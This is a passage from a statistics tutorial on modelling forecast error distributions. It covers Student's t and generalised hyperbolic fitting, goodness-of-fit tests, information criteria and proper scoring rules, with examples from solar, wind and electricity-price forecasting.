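Danner and de Meer report an average kurtosis of 4.87 for a solar installation in Nevada. They used observed weather as the input, so the errors came only from their model of the installation. For a t distribution, this kurtosis gives $\nu=4+6/(4.87-3)\approx7.2$. Mistaking 4.87 for the excess kurtosis would give $\nu\approx5.2$. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the scale is $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}\approx0.85$. The 99% quantile is then 2.53, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution, but the 95% quantile is slightly smaller than the normal one, at 1.60 compared with 1.64.

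*Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026), a paper on statistical computation, uses the same formula and warns that it can fail when the true distribution isn't a Student's t. The formula can also fail when it is. A sample kurtosis is always finite, so if it exceeds 3 the formula gives a $\nu$ above 4, however heavy the tails are. If it is below 3, as for the temperature errors, the formula gives a $\nu$ that is impossible or much too low. Small samples also bias the estimate. Bastianin's average kurtosis of 4.6 in samples of 50 implies a $\nu$ of 7.8 instead of the true 5.

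### Fitting Student's t by likelihood

Maximum likelihood doesn't need the fourth power of any error. In large samples it is also efficient for Student's t, according to *Stein's Method of Moments* (2023), which means that no other regular estimator has a smaller variance. Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$m=\frac{\sum w_ie_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad s^2=\frac1n\sum w_i(e_i-m)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+(e_i-m)^2/s^2}.$$

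The formulas for $m$ and $s$ are weighted versions of those for the normal distribution, with less weight on errors far from $m$. The weights depend on $m$ and $s$, so the computer starts with initial values for both, calculates the weights, updates $m$ and $s$, and repeats until the values settle. It finds $\nu$ by numerical search.

For example, the best fit to the 99 nearly normal errors plus an error of 8 has $\nu\approx4.5$ and $s\approx0.87$, and the error of 8 has about 5% of the weight of an error at the centre.

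| Quantile | Normal fit without the error of 8 | Normal fit with it | Student's t fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

A normal distribution can fit the outlier only by becoming wider everywhere, which raises the 95% quantile by a third. The t distribution changes mostly further out. However, $\nu$ depends almost entirely on that one error, since a normal distribution fits the other 99 well. An approximate 95% interval for a parameter contains the values whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it includes every $\nu$ from about 2.5 to 10. The kurtosis formula also happens to give 4.5, but it doesn't show this uncertainty.

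*Quasi-Likelihood Analysis for Student-Lévy Regression* (2023) notes that estimates of $\nu$ can become less stable as the true value rises. But confusing $\nu=10$ with $\nu=20$ hardly changes a buffer, because with a standard deviation of 1, the 99% quantiles are 2.47 and 2.40. If the tails are no heavier than normal, the likelihood may keep rising as $\nu$ grows. *Alternatives to the EM Algorithm for ML-Estimation* (Hasannasab, Hertrich and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats infinite $\nu$, the normal distribution, as a separate case in its proof that a best fit exists. Many programs instead search over $1/\nu$, which is zero for the normal.

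Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, tested how well $\nu$ can be estimated when the centre of the distribution depends on several explanatory variables, as it does when a forecaster models the bias. With 300 observations and a true $\nu$ of 2, the typical error in the estimate was about 0.35 for up to 20 coefficients but 1.7 for 80. Adjusting for the number of estimated coefficients reduced the error of 1.7 to 0.9. With only 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the optimisation failed in two thirds of runs, and even apparently successful runs could be unreliable because the likelihood was so flat. For small samples, they cite older advice to fix $\nu$ in advance.

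*Stable distributions* have still heavier tails, except for the normal, which is the only one with a finite variance. The sum of independent errors from a stable distribution has the same shape as each error, only shifted and stretched. The non-normal members have a tail index $a$ below 2, so the RMSE does not converge as the sample grows. The spread of a sum of $L$ errors grows as $L^{1/a}$. With $a=1.5$, it grows by a factor of 2.5 over four periods, compared with 2 under the square-root rule. Most stable densities have no simple formula, and a stable distribution is a poor choice for a quantity with fixed limits, because such a quantity has a finite variance.

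### Building the generalised hyperbolic family

Student's t has no skewness. The generalised hyperbolic (GH) family adds it by extending an idea from the discussion of changing spread: a normal distribution whose variance is itself random has heavy tails. In the GH family, the random variance also shifts the mean. Each error arises as

$$e=\mu+\beta W+\sqrt W\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $W$ is an independent positive one. Once $W$ is known, the error is normal with mean $\mu+\beta W$ and variance $W$.

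For example, with $\beta=0.4$ and $\mu=-0.5$, the calm and volatile days above (variances 0.25 and 2.25) have average errors of −0.4 and +0.4. The overall bias is zero and the errors are normal on each day, but the pooled errors have a skewness of 0.72 because they vary more on the days when their average is positive. A negative $\beta$ would make the skewness negative.

The GH family replaces these two variances with a continuous range. $W$ follows a *generalised inverse Gaussian distribution*, a flexible distribution for positive quantities with density proportional to

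$$w^{\lambda-1}\exp\left[-\tfrac12\left(\frac{\delta^2}{w}+(\alpha^2-\beta^2)w\right)\right].$$

The first term in the exponent makes very small variances rare and the second makes very large ones rare. Averaging the normal density over all values of $W$ gives the GH density, here in the form that Weibel, Breymann and Lüthi (2023), in *ghyp*, the guide to a software package for the family, describe as the most widely used:

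$$f(e)=\frac{(\alpha^2-\beta^2)^{\lambda/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\alpha^{\lambda-1/2}\,\delta^{\lambda}K_\lambda\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\alpha^2-\beta^2}\right)}\;q^{\lambda-1/2}\,K_{\lambda-1/2}(\alpha q)\,e^{\beta(e-\mu)},\qquad q=\sqrt{\delta^2+(e-\mu)^2}.$$

$K$ is a modified Bessel function, which software can calculate. It falls roughly exponentially for large arguments. The last factor is a power of $e$ (about 2.718). Van Wyk, Azzalini and Bekker, in *Computational aspects of likelihood-based inference for the univariate generalized hyperbolic distribution*, trace the family to Barndorff-Nielsen's 1977 work on sand grain sizes and describe the five parameters as follows.

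| Parameter | Main role |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Location |
| $\delta$ | Shape near the peak; larger values make it flatter |
| $\alpha$ | Weight of the tails; larger values make them lighter |
| $\beta$ | Asymmetry; between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and zero for a symmetric distribution |
| $\lambda$ | Type of distribution, with effects on both centre and tails |

The roles overlap. The mean is $\mu+\beta\,\mathbb{E}W$ and the variance is $\mathbb{E}W+\beta^2\operatorname{Var}W$, so no parameter is simply the bias or the standard deviation.

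Fixing some of the parameters, or letting them approach a limit, produces many familiar distributions. Bagnato, Farcomeni and Punzo (2023), in *The generalized hyperbolic family and automatic model selection through the multiple-choice LASSO*, count 72 combinations of these restrictions, 16 of which have a clear interpretation. The most common ones follow.

| Distribution | Restriction |
|---|---|
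| Hyperbolic | $\lambda=1$ |
| Normal-inverse Gaussian | $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ |
| Variance gamma | $\lambda>0$, $\delta\to0$ |
| Laplace | $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0$, $\delta\to0$ |
| Skewed t | $\lambda=-\nu/2$, $\alpha\to\lvert\beta\rvert$ |
| Student's t | $\lambda=-\nu/2$, $\beta=0$, $\alpha\to0$, with $\delta=s\sqrt\nu$ |
| Normal | $\beta=0$, $\alpha\to\infty$ and $\delta\to\infty$, with $\delta/\alpha\to\sigma^2$ |

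The GH family also has a multivariate version, which describes the errors at several lead times jointly. Weibel and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of its components is also GH, so a joint fit to 24 hourly errors directly gives the distribution of their daily total. The joint fit makes the strong assumption that a single random $W$ scales the errors at all 24 hours.

### Exponential and power-law tails

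For large errors, the Bessel function makes the GH density fall as

$$|e|^{\lambda-1}e^{-\alpha|e|+\beta e}.$$

Unless $\alpha$ equals $|\beta|$, both tails are essentially exponential, with rate $\alpha-\beta$ on the right and $\alpha+\beta$ on the left. Each further unit of error then reduces the density by roughly the same factor, and skewness, kurtosis and all higher moments are finite. In a power-law tail, each further unit reduces the density by a smaller proportion than the last. The skewed t has one tail of each type. If $\beta$ is positive, the right tail follows a power law, falling as $e^{-\nu/2-1}$, where $e$ is the forecast error, and the left tail is exponential.

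The Laplace distribution and Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom show how far from the mean this difference begins to matter. Both are symmetric with a kurtosis of 6. The table gives their quantiles for a standard deviation of 1.

| Quantile | Normal | Laplace (exponential tail) | Student's t, $\nu=6$ (power-law tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.77 | 2.57 |
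| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.39 | 4.25 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 6.02 | 6.55 |

The distribution with the exponential tail is the more cautious choice up to the 99.9% quantile. The power law is more cautious only for rarer errors, and a few hundred observations contain almost no information about those.

### Fitting the GH family

One of the two main ways to maximise the GH likelihood is the *expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm*, which treats the unknown variance $W_i$ behind each error as missing data. Given the current parameters and the error $e_i$, $W_i$ again has a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, so the algorithm can calculate the expected values of $W_i$, $1/W_i$ and $\ln W_i$. It uses these in place of the missing data to update the location and skewness by weighted averages, finds the shape parameters numerically, and repeats the process with the new parameters. The weighted formulas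 for Student's t are a special case in which $w_i$ is the expected value of $1/W_i$, up to a constant. A large error gets a small weight because it probably came from a volatile day.

The alternative is to give the density to a general optimiser. Van Wyk and colleagues report that the popular R packages for single-variable fits use the Nelder-Mead method, which compares function values at a few points and moves towards the better ones without using derivatives. Both approaches need starting values, for which Weibel and colleagues suggest a symmetric distribution with $\lambda=1$ and the sample mean and variance.

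The result of a fit can depend on the starting values. Van Wyk and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic subfamily to returns on the New York Stock Exchange composite index from 625 starting points. Nelder-Mead came close to the best log-likelihood from 117 of them, while EM did so from 109 and failed to converge from 275. Their method, which alternates between optimising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and optimising $\delta$ and $\mu$, came close from all 625. For the full GH distribution, it took about 69 seconds per fit, compared with 0.23 seconds for Nelder-Mead.

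A likelihood can also have several peaks. For 2,020 daily returns on American Express shares, van Wyk and colleagues found peaks with log-likelihoods of 2,022 and 1,952. The optimiser reached the lower peak when it started from estimates based on the sample moments, which is a common choice. A basic precaution is to run the optimiser from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Bagnato and colleagues also run two different optimisers, because they sometimes give different results or fail.

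A better optimiser cannot help when the likelihood is nearly flat, because quite different parameters then fit the data almost equally well, as they do for the New York index.

| Fit | $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GH | 0.81 | 213 | −5.9 | 0.0022 | 6,408.31 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 225 | −5.8 | 0.0016 | 6,408.27 |
| Normal-inverse Gaussian | −0.5 | 136 | −8.8 | 0.0059 | 6,406.74 |
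| Skewed t | −1.96 | 9.9 | −9.9 | 0.0094 | 6,402.09 |

Freeing $\lambda$ improves the hyperbolic fit's log-likelihood by only 0.04. *A Mixture of Generalized Hyperbolic Distributions* (2013) proves that the parameters are *identifiable* in the single-variable case, meaning that different values always give different distributions. But those distributions can be so similar that they can't be told apart in a sample of realistic size. When van Wyk and colleagues simulated data with a true $\lambda$ of 0.81, the average estimate was −9.2 in samples of 50, −0.1 in samples of 100, 0.64 in samples of 1,000 and 0.76 in samples of 10,000.

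Some software adds an exact redundancy to this approximate one by including a separate scale for $Z$ in the formula. Doubling $W$ and adjusting the other parameters then gives the same distribution, so the program has to fix one of the two scales, for example by setting the average of $W$ to 1. The likelihood can also be infinite, which *Clustering using skewed multivariate heavy tailed distributions with flexible tail behaviour* (2014) mentions as a source of computational difficulties. The density of a variance gamma distribution with $\lambda$ of one half or less is infinite at $\mu$, so placing $\mu$ exactly on a recorded error makes the likelihood infinite even if the distribution fits the other errors poorly.

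The usual remedy is to fix $\lambda$ and fit a subfamily, such as the hyperbolic or normal-inverse Gaussian. Van Wyk and colleagues recommend this over estimating all five parameters. Bagnato and colleagues automate the choice of subfamily with a likelihood penalty that pulls the parameters towards the values that define subfamilies. They tested the method on eight distributions, simulating 50 samples of 1,000 two-dimensional observations from each. Its worst result was on normal data, where it selected the right distribution for 42 of the 50 samples and a skewed t for the other eight.

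Near-redundancy does little harm to a user who needs only quantiles within the range of the data, because parameters that give almost the same curve also give almost the same quantiles there. But it makes the parameters hard to interpret. If $\lambda$ is 1 for errors at noon and −0.5 for errors at one o'clock, the two distributions may still be practically identical. The standard formulas for parameter uncertainty also fail when the likelihood is flat, so it is safer to bootstrap the required quantile.

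### Quantities with limits

The normal, Student's t and GH distributions extend to infinity, but wind power forecast errors are bounded because a wind farm cannot produce less than zero or more than its capacity. *Wind Power Forecasting Error Distributions* (Hodge, Lew and colleagues, 2012) divides errors by capacity, which confines them to the range from −1 to 1. The limits for any particular forecast are tighter and depend on the forecast. When the forecast is 10% of capacity, for example, the error must be between −10% and +90%.

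In one study, day-ahead forecast errors for Texas had a standard deviation of about 12% of capacity. If the forecast is 10% of capacity, an unbiased normal distribution with this spread gives negative output a 20% probability. Correcting for these impossible values introduces a bias when the forecast is low. Assigning their probability to an output of exactly zero raises the mean from 10% to about 11%, and removing them and rescaling the rest of the distribution raises it to 14%.

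The *beta distribution* has the limits built in. For an output $y$ between 0 and 1, its density is proportional to $y^{a-1}(1-y)^{b-1}$. To give it a mean equal to the forecast $F$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, set

$$a=Fk,\qquad b=(1-F)k,\qquad k=\frac{F(1-F)}{\sigma^2}-1 .$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, a forecast of 0.1 gives $a=0.8$ and $b=7.2$. The skewness is 1.6 for this forecast, 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and −1.6 for one of 0.9. If low and high forecasts are equally common, the pooled errors can be symmetric even though most forecasts have skewed errors. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) also describes day-ahead wind errors as typically asymmetric and dependent on the forecast level. A beta distribution gives no probability to an output of exactly zero or exactly full capacity, but wind farms often reach both, so the model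 may need separate probabilities for them.

Another approach is to group the errors and fit each group separately. *A Data-driven Probabilistic-based Flexibility Region Estimation Method for Aggregated Distributed Energy Resources* (2021) groups solar errors by weather and power level. For cloudy days at 50–75% of rated power, it needs a mixture of three normal distributions. Such a mixture can have several peaks, unlike a GH distribution, but it has eight parameters and its tails are still normal. Groups used for a decision must be based on the forecast, because the actual output is not yet known.

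### The empirical distribution and kernel estimates

An analyst can also use the *empirical distribution* instead of choosing a family. It gives each of the $n$ recorded errors a probability of $1/n$, preserves any skewness, gaps or multiple peaks in the data, and is simple to sample from. Its accuracy depends on the number of errors. With 300 independent errors, the estimated probability that an error falls below a value near the 95% quantile has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

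*Kernel density estimation* smooths the empirical distribution by replacing each error with a small curve, usually a normal one:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-e_i}{h}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The *bandwidth* $h$ sets the width of the curves. If it is too small, the estimate has a bump at every error, and if it is too large, real features disappear. A common rule, designed for nearly normal data, is $h=1.06\,\hat\sigma n^{-1/5}$. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Networked Microgrids* (2021) applies a kernel estimate to solar forecast errors at a dam in Kenya, with 365 errors for each time of day. For errors at 11:45, it compares the result with a fitted normal curve.

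With 365 errors, the rule gives a bandwidth $h$ of about a third of the standard deviation. Smoothing adds $h^2$ to the variance, so the kernel estimate's standard deviation is about 5% larger than that of the data. Smoothing can also give probability to physically impossible values, such as negative output.

Neither method gives much information about errors beyond the largest on record. Suppose 365 errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the largest is 3. The table compares the probability of an error above 4 under five descriptions with this standard deviation. It ignores the slight increase in standard deviation that the kernel causes.

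| Description | Probability of an error above 4 |
|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | 0 |
| Kernel estimate | 1 in 340,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 32,000 |
| Student's t, $\nu=6$ | 1 in 740 |
| Laplace | 1 in 570 |

The kernel figure comes almost entirely from the small curve around the single error of 3, so it depends on the bandwidth and provides no real information about larger errors. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next one has a 1 in 366 chance of exceeding all 365 on record, whatever that distribution is. Estimating how far it might exceed them requires an assumption about the tail. An analyst who trusts the record but needs to consider errors slightly larger than those in it can use the empirical distribution up to a high threshold and a generalised Pareto tail above that threshold.

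## How should fitted distributions be compared?

An analyst who has fitted normal, Student's t and GH distributions to the same errors still has to choose among them. A Q-Q plot shows where each distribution departs from the data, but most people want a number when they are comparing several families at dozens of lead times. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the errors could plausibly have come from a particular distribution, while information criteria and scores rank several distributions.

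### Measuring the gap between two curves

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares two curves. One is the empirical distribution function $F_n(x)$, the share of recorded errors at or below $x$, and the other is the fitted distribution function $F(x)$. The test uses the largest vertical gap between them:

$$D=\max_x|F_n(x)-F(x)| .$$

Half of the ten temperature errors are −2 °C or lower, while the fitted normal distribution gives such errors a probability of 35%. This is the largest gap, so $D=0.15$.

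The *Cramér-von Mises test* averages the squared gap over the whole fitted distribution, which has density $f$:

$$W^2=n\int \big(F_n(x)-F(x)\big)^2 f(x)\,dx .$$

A gap that persists over a wide range raises $W^2$ more than an isolated gap of the same height, although $D$ is the same for both.

The *p-value* is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the errors are independent draws from the tested distribution. It is not the probability that the errors follow that distribution. A large p-value can mean that there are too few errors to reveal a difference. A largest gap of 0.01 is undetectable with 300 errors, but with 50,000 it gives a p-value of about 0.0001, even if the gap is too small to change anybody's buffer.

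Both tests depend mostly on the middle of the distribution, because both curves rise from 0 to 1 and must be close together in the tails. Take a normal distribution and a Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 4 is about 43 times as likely under the t distribution, but the curves differ there by only 0.13 percentage points. They differ most, by 3 percentage points, about 0.7 standard deviations from the centre. The *Anderson-Darling test* gives the tails more weight by dividing the squared gap between the curves by $F(1-F)$.

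### Why a fitted distribution passes too easily

The standard p-values assume that the analyst chose the distribution without looking at the errors. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data and makes the gap $D$ smaller than it would be for the true distribution. *Phase space parametrization of rain* (2012) gives the usual 5% limit for $D$ as $1.358/\sqrt n$ in samples of more than 35 and notes that the correct limit after fitting is always lower. For a normal distribution with a fitted mean and standard deviation, the correct limit is roughly $0.9/\sqrt n$.

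With 300 errors, the two limits are 0.078 and 0.052. A gap of 0.06 passes the standard test with a p-value above 0.2, although the correct p-value is about 0.01. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality* warns climate researchers that more data does not fix the problem. *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit* (Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan, 2024) notes that people have "discovered" the problem several times.

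Passing the standard test is therefore weak evidence that the distribution fits, but a rejection is still valid if the errors are independent, because the correct p-value is even smaller than the reported one.

The *parametric bootstrap* gives a correct p-value by putting simulated errors through the same fitting process:

1. Fit the family to the $n$ recorded errors and calculate $D$.
2. Draw $n$ values from the fitted distribution.
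3. Fit the family again to these simulated values, and calculate the distance between them and their own fitted curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the share of simulated distances that are at least as large as $D$. This is the p-value.

Skipping the new fit in step 3 repeats the original mistake. *Parametric Bootstrap of Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test* (2024), a worked example in R, applies the method to 200 values from a normal distribution. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.83, and the bootstrap gives 0.445. Both correctly accept the normal distribution, but the standard test makes the fit look much better than it is.

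The same steps work for $W^2$ and for any family the analyst can fit and simulate. They can be slow for the full GH distribution. Van Wyk and colleagues report 69 seconds per fit for their most reliable method, so 1,000 repetitions would take about 19 hours. *Goodness-of-fit testing based on a weighted bootstrap* (2012) describes a shortcut for large samples that avoids the repeated fits. A similar shortcut had earlier cut the computing time from about a day to minutes for some models with many variables and parameters.

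### Autocorrelation and repeated tests

Positive autocorrelation has the opposite effect from fitting. It makes the test reject too often, because the empirical distribution of correlated errors strays further from the true one. If an analyst fits the parameters and also ignores autocorrelation, the reported p-value may be too large or too small, so even a rejection is unreliable.

*Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by using the block bootstrap and refitting the family to each resampled series. Any misfit between the recorded errors and the family carries over to the resampled errors, so the method subtracts the average gap between the resampled data and the fitted curve before finding the largest remaining gap.

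In one set of simulations, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected a normal distribution in 5.5% of samples of 100 independent values. The rate rose to 7.3% when the correlation between neighbouring values was 0.71. It reached 17% when the correlation was 0.92, and was still 12% at that correlation with 800 values. The paper reporting these simulations recommends at least 400 observations when dependence is moderate.

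They also tested four years of daily returns on the S&P 500. The block method rejected the normal distribution with a p-value of 0.0001. For Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, it gave a p-value of 0.061, while two bootstraps that ignored dependence gave 0.022 and 0.014, so only the bootstraps that ignored dependence rejected it at the 5% level. The block method did not reject t distributions with 3 or 4 degrees of freedom either. Several distributions can therefore pass the test, and these three imply very different extremes.

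Testing many sets of errors also produces false rejections. With 24 leads and a 5% level, an analyst should expect 1.2 rejections even if every fitted distribution is right. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one rejection is 71%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.2%. This makes real misfits harder to detect, so it also helps to check whether the rejections cluster, for example at midday leads.

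P-values are a poor basis for ranking families of distributions, because a family with more parameters can fit any set of errors more closely, including features that arose by chance.

### AIC and BIC

Information criteria charge for this flexibility. If $\hat\ell$ is the highest log-likelihood that a family reaches with $k$ parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\hat\ell,\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\hat\ell ,$$

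and lower values are better. The reasoning behind AIC is that a likelihood calculated on the errors used for fitting is too optimistic about new errors, by about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the families, and its penalty grows with the sample.

GH has three more parameters than the normal, so it has a better AIC only if its log-likelihood is more than 3 higher. For a better BIC, its log-likelihood must be higher by more than $1.5\ln n$, which is 8.6 for 300 errors and 13.8 for 10,000. Suppose fits to 300 errors give these results.

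| Family | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | −425.7 | 855.4 | 862.8 |
| Student's t | 3 | −418.9 | 843.8 | 854.9 |
| GH | 5 | −416.4 | 842.8 | 861.3 |

The normal distribution ranks last under both AIC and BIC. GH has two more parameters than Student's t and increases the log-likelihood by 2.5. This puts GH slightly ahead by AIC, which requires a gain of more than 2 for two extra parameters, but well behind by BIC, which requires 5.7. AIC's justification is more relevant if the aim is to predict new errors, but an AIC difference of 1 is too small to choose between the two distributions.

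The comparison is valid only if every family is fitted to the same errors in the same units. Autocorrelation in the errors exaggerates the gains in fit from one family to another. In the extreme case where every error appears twice in the record, all differences in log-likelihood double while AIC's penalties stay the same.

A single error can also decide the comparison. For the 99 nearly normal errors and the error of 8, the log-likelihood is about 14 higher under Student's t than under the normal, and the error of 8 accounts for about 11 of that difference. AIC also only ranks the candidates, so the distribution with the lowest AIC may still describe the errors poorly.

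### Likelihood-ratio tests at the edge of a family

When one family is a special case of another, a *likelihood-ratio test* can check whether the extra parameters are needed. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood:

$$\Lambda=2(\hat\ell_{\text{large}}-\hat\ell_{\text{small}}).$$

If the smaller family is correct, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. For the New York stock index, the log-likelihood of the full GH fit was only 0.04 higher than that of the hyperbolic fit ($\lambda=1$), which gives $\Lambda=0.08$ and a p-value of 0.78. The normal-inverse Gaussian fit ($\lambda=-0.5$) gives $\Lambda=3.14$ and a p-value of 0.08. The test rejects neither value of $\lambda$ at the 5% level.

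The chi-squared result requires the smaller family to lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the estimate can fall on either side of the value that gives the smaller family. The normal distribution is at the edge of the Student's t family, because it has $1/\nu=0$ and $1/\nu$ cannot be negative. In large normal samples, the best estimate of $1/\nu$ is exactly zero about half of the time, which makes $\Lambda$ zero. The 5% limit for $\Lambda$ is therefore 2.71, not 3.84, and anyone who uses 3.84 will fail to detect some heavy tails.

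The normal limit of the GH family is even more irregular, because two parameters go to infinity and $\lambda$ no longer has any effect, so the errors provide no information about it. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom is therefore not justified here. Analysts can again use the parametric bootstrap, simulating errors from the fitted normal, fitting both families to each sample and recording $\Lambda$. AIC's penalty of one unit per parameter relies on similar conditions, so the threshold of 3 is only a rough guide for this pair.

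### Scoring distributions on new errors

Many of these difficulties disappear if the analyst fits each family to earlier errors and scores it on later ones. A flexible family that has fitted noise then scores worse, so the comparison needs no separate penalty for the number of parameters. The errors should be split by date, because a random split puts neighbouring, correlated errors in both sets.

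A *scoring rule* $S(F,y)$ assigns a penalty when the forecast distribution is $F$ and the outcome is $y$. It is *proper* if reporting the true distribution minimizes the expected penalty. This extends consistent scoring functions from single numbers to whole distributions. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) discusses the two most common examples.

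The *log score* is $-\ln f(y)$, so a forecast does well if it gave a high density to what happened. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the lowest average log score on past errors. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast's distribution function and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

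where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. It has the same units as the errors. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so its average can be compared directly with an MAE.

*Quantile loss*, also called pinball loss, applies the lopsided penalty introduced earlier to one quantile of the forecast. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss integrated over probabilities from 0 to 1, as *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026) notes.

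The table gives scores for two distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the normal and Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom, at an ordinary error of 0.5 and a rare error of 4.

| Score | Error 0.5, normal | Error 0.5, t | Error 4, normal | Error 4, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.04 | 0.97 | 8.92 | 6.39 |
| CRPS | 0.33 | 0.32 | 3.44 | 3.46 |
| Quantile loss at 99% | 0.018 | 0.021 | 1.66 | 1.42 |

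When the large error occurs, the log score is much better for the t distribution than for the normal. The CRPS is nearly the same for both, and for the error of 4 it is slightly better for the normal. This is because the CRPS depends on how far the outcome is from the bulk of the forecast, and very little on whether the forecast probability of such an error was one in 740 or one in 32,000. However, the log score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome a density of zero, and it cannot be used on an empirical distribution, which has no density.

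Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. Someone facing a newsvendor problem with a critical ratio of 95% should look first at the quantile loss at 95%, because it is proportional to the newsvendor's cost.

Analysts often use the *Diebold-Mariano test* to check whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance. The test statistic is $\sqrt n\,\bar d/\hat\sigma$, where $\bar d$ is the average score difference over $n$ outcomes and $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for autocorrelation. An average difference of 0.02 over 400 outcomes with $\hat\sigma=0.3$ gives 1.33, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

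### Histograms of forecast probabilities

To find out what is wrong with a forecast, which a score does not reveal, the analyst can plot a histogram of $u=F(y)$, the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome. Calculating $u$ is called the *probability integral transform*, and Pinson and colleagues began building their scenarios with this step. The histogram should be flat if the forecast distributions are right.

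A U-shaped histogram means that the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If high values of $u$ are too common, outcomes tend to exceed the forecast. A normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed errors typically produces too many values in the middle and at both extremes, with dips in between.

With 300 errors and ten bars, each bar should contain about 30 errors, give or take 5. The extreme tail is harder to check. On average, three errors should exceed the 99% quantile, but even with a perfect forecast there is about an 8% chance that six or more will.

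A flat histogram also doesn't prove that the forecast uses the available information. In the example of calm and volatile days, the pooled distribution gives a flat histogram over all days, although it is wrong on every day. Separate histograms for the days the forecaster expected to be calm and the days they expected to be volatile would reveal this.

### A ranking by the error of the mean

*Estimating Dynamic Conditional Spread Densities to Optimise Daily Storage Trading of Electricity* (Abramova and Bunn, 2019) compares distribution families for a decision that depends on the whole distribution. A battery operator earns the difference between the electricity prices in two hours, which traders call a spread. The study covered all 276 pairs of hours in the German day-ahead market from 2012 to early 2017. These spreads are far from normally distributed, with skewness between −8.3 and 7.9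 and kurtosis between about 7 and 143.

Abramova and Bunn fitted six four-parameter families of distributions, letting the parameters depend on forecasts of wind, sun and demand, among other things. They ranked the families on 383 later days, once by the RMSE of each distribution's mean and once by the average quantile loss from the 1% to the 99% quantile. They argued that the RMSE reflects the fit of "the entire distribution specification" because all four parameters enter the formula for the mean.

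That argument fails because the RMSE depends on the parameters only through the mean. The normal and Student's t distributions in the table above both have a mean of 0, so they have the same RMSE on any set of outcomes, even one with many extreme values. A family could therefore rank first by RMSE even if its tails were badly wrong.

One version of the skewed t, which the study calls ST5, ranked first most often by both measures, for 110 spreads by RMSE and 123 by quantile loss. The order below it changed considerably. ST2, another version, ranked first for 60 spreads by RMSE but 27 by quantile loss, while ST1 rose from 11 to 33. A researcher who used RMSE would often have picked a different family from one who used quantile loss.

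Abramova and Bunn used quantile loss as their main measure, with RMSE as an additional check in the published version of their study, *Forecasting the Intra-Day Spread Densities of Electricity Prices* (2020). On a further 383 days, the chosen families had a lower quantile loss than the normal distribution for 258 of the 276 spreads. Up to 13 of those 258 were spreads for which the normal model had failed to produce enough forecasts. The advantage was significant at the 5% level in Diebold-Mariano tests for 161 spreads. Chance alone would explain about 11, so the case against the normal distribution is strong.

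The evidence on extreme tails is weaker because quantile loss up to 99% contains little information about rarer events. The study also left the outermost quantiles out of the average when the software could not calculate them.

### The trap of scoring only extreme outcomes

Comparing forecasts only on the days when large errors occurred is misleading, even if those errors matter most. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a simulation. Each outcome is normally distributed, with a mean that varies from case to case, and the outcomes as a whole have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows the true distribution in each case. The "unconditional" forecaster always issues the overall distribution. The "extremist" knows the true distribution but always shifts it up by 2.5.

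| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
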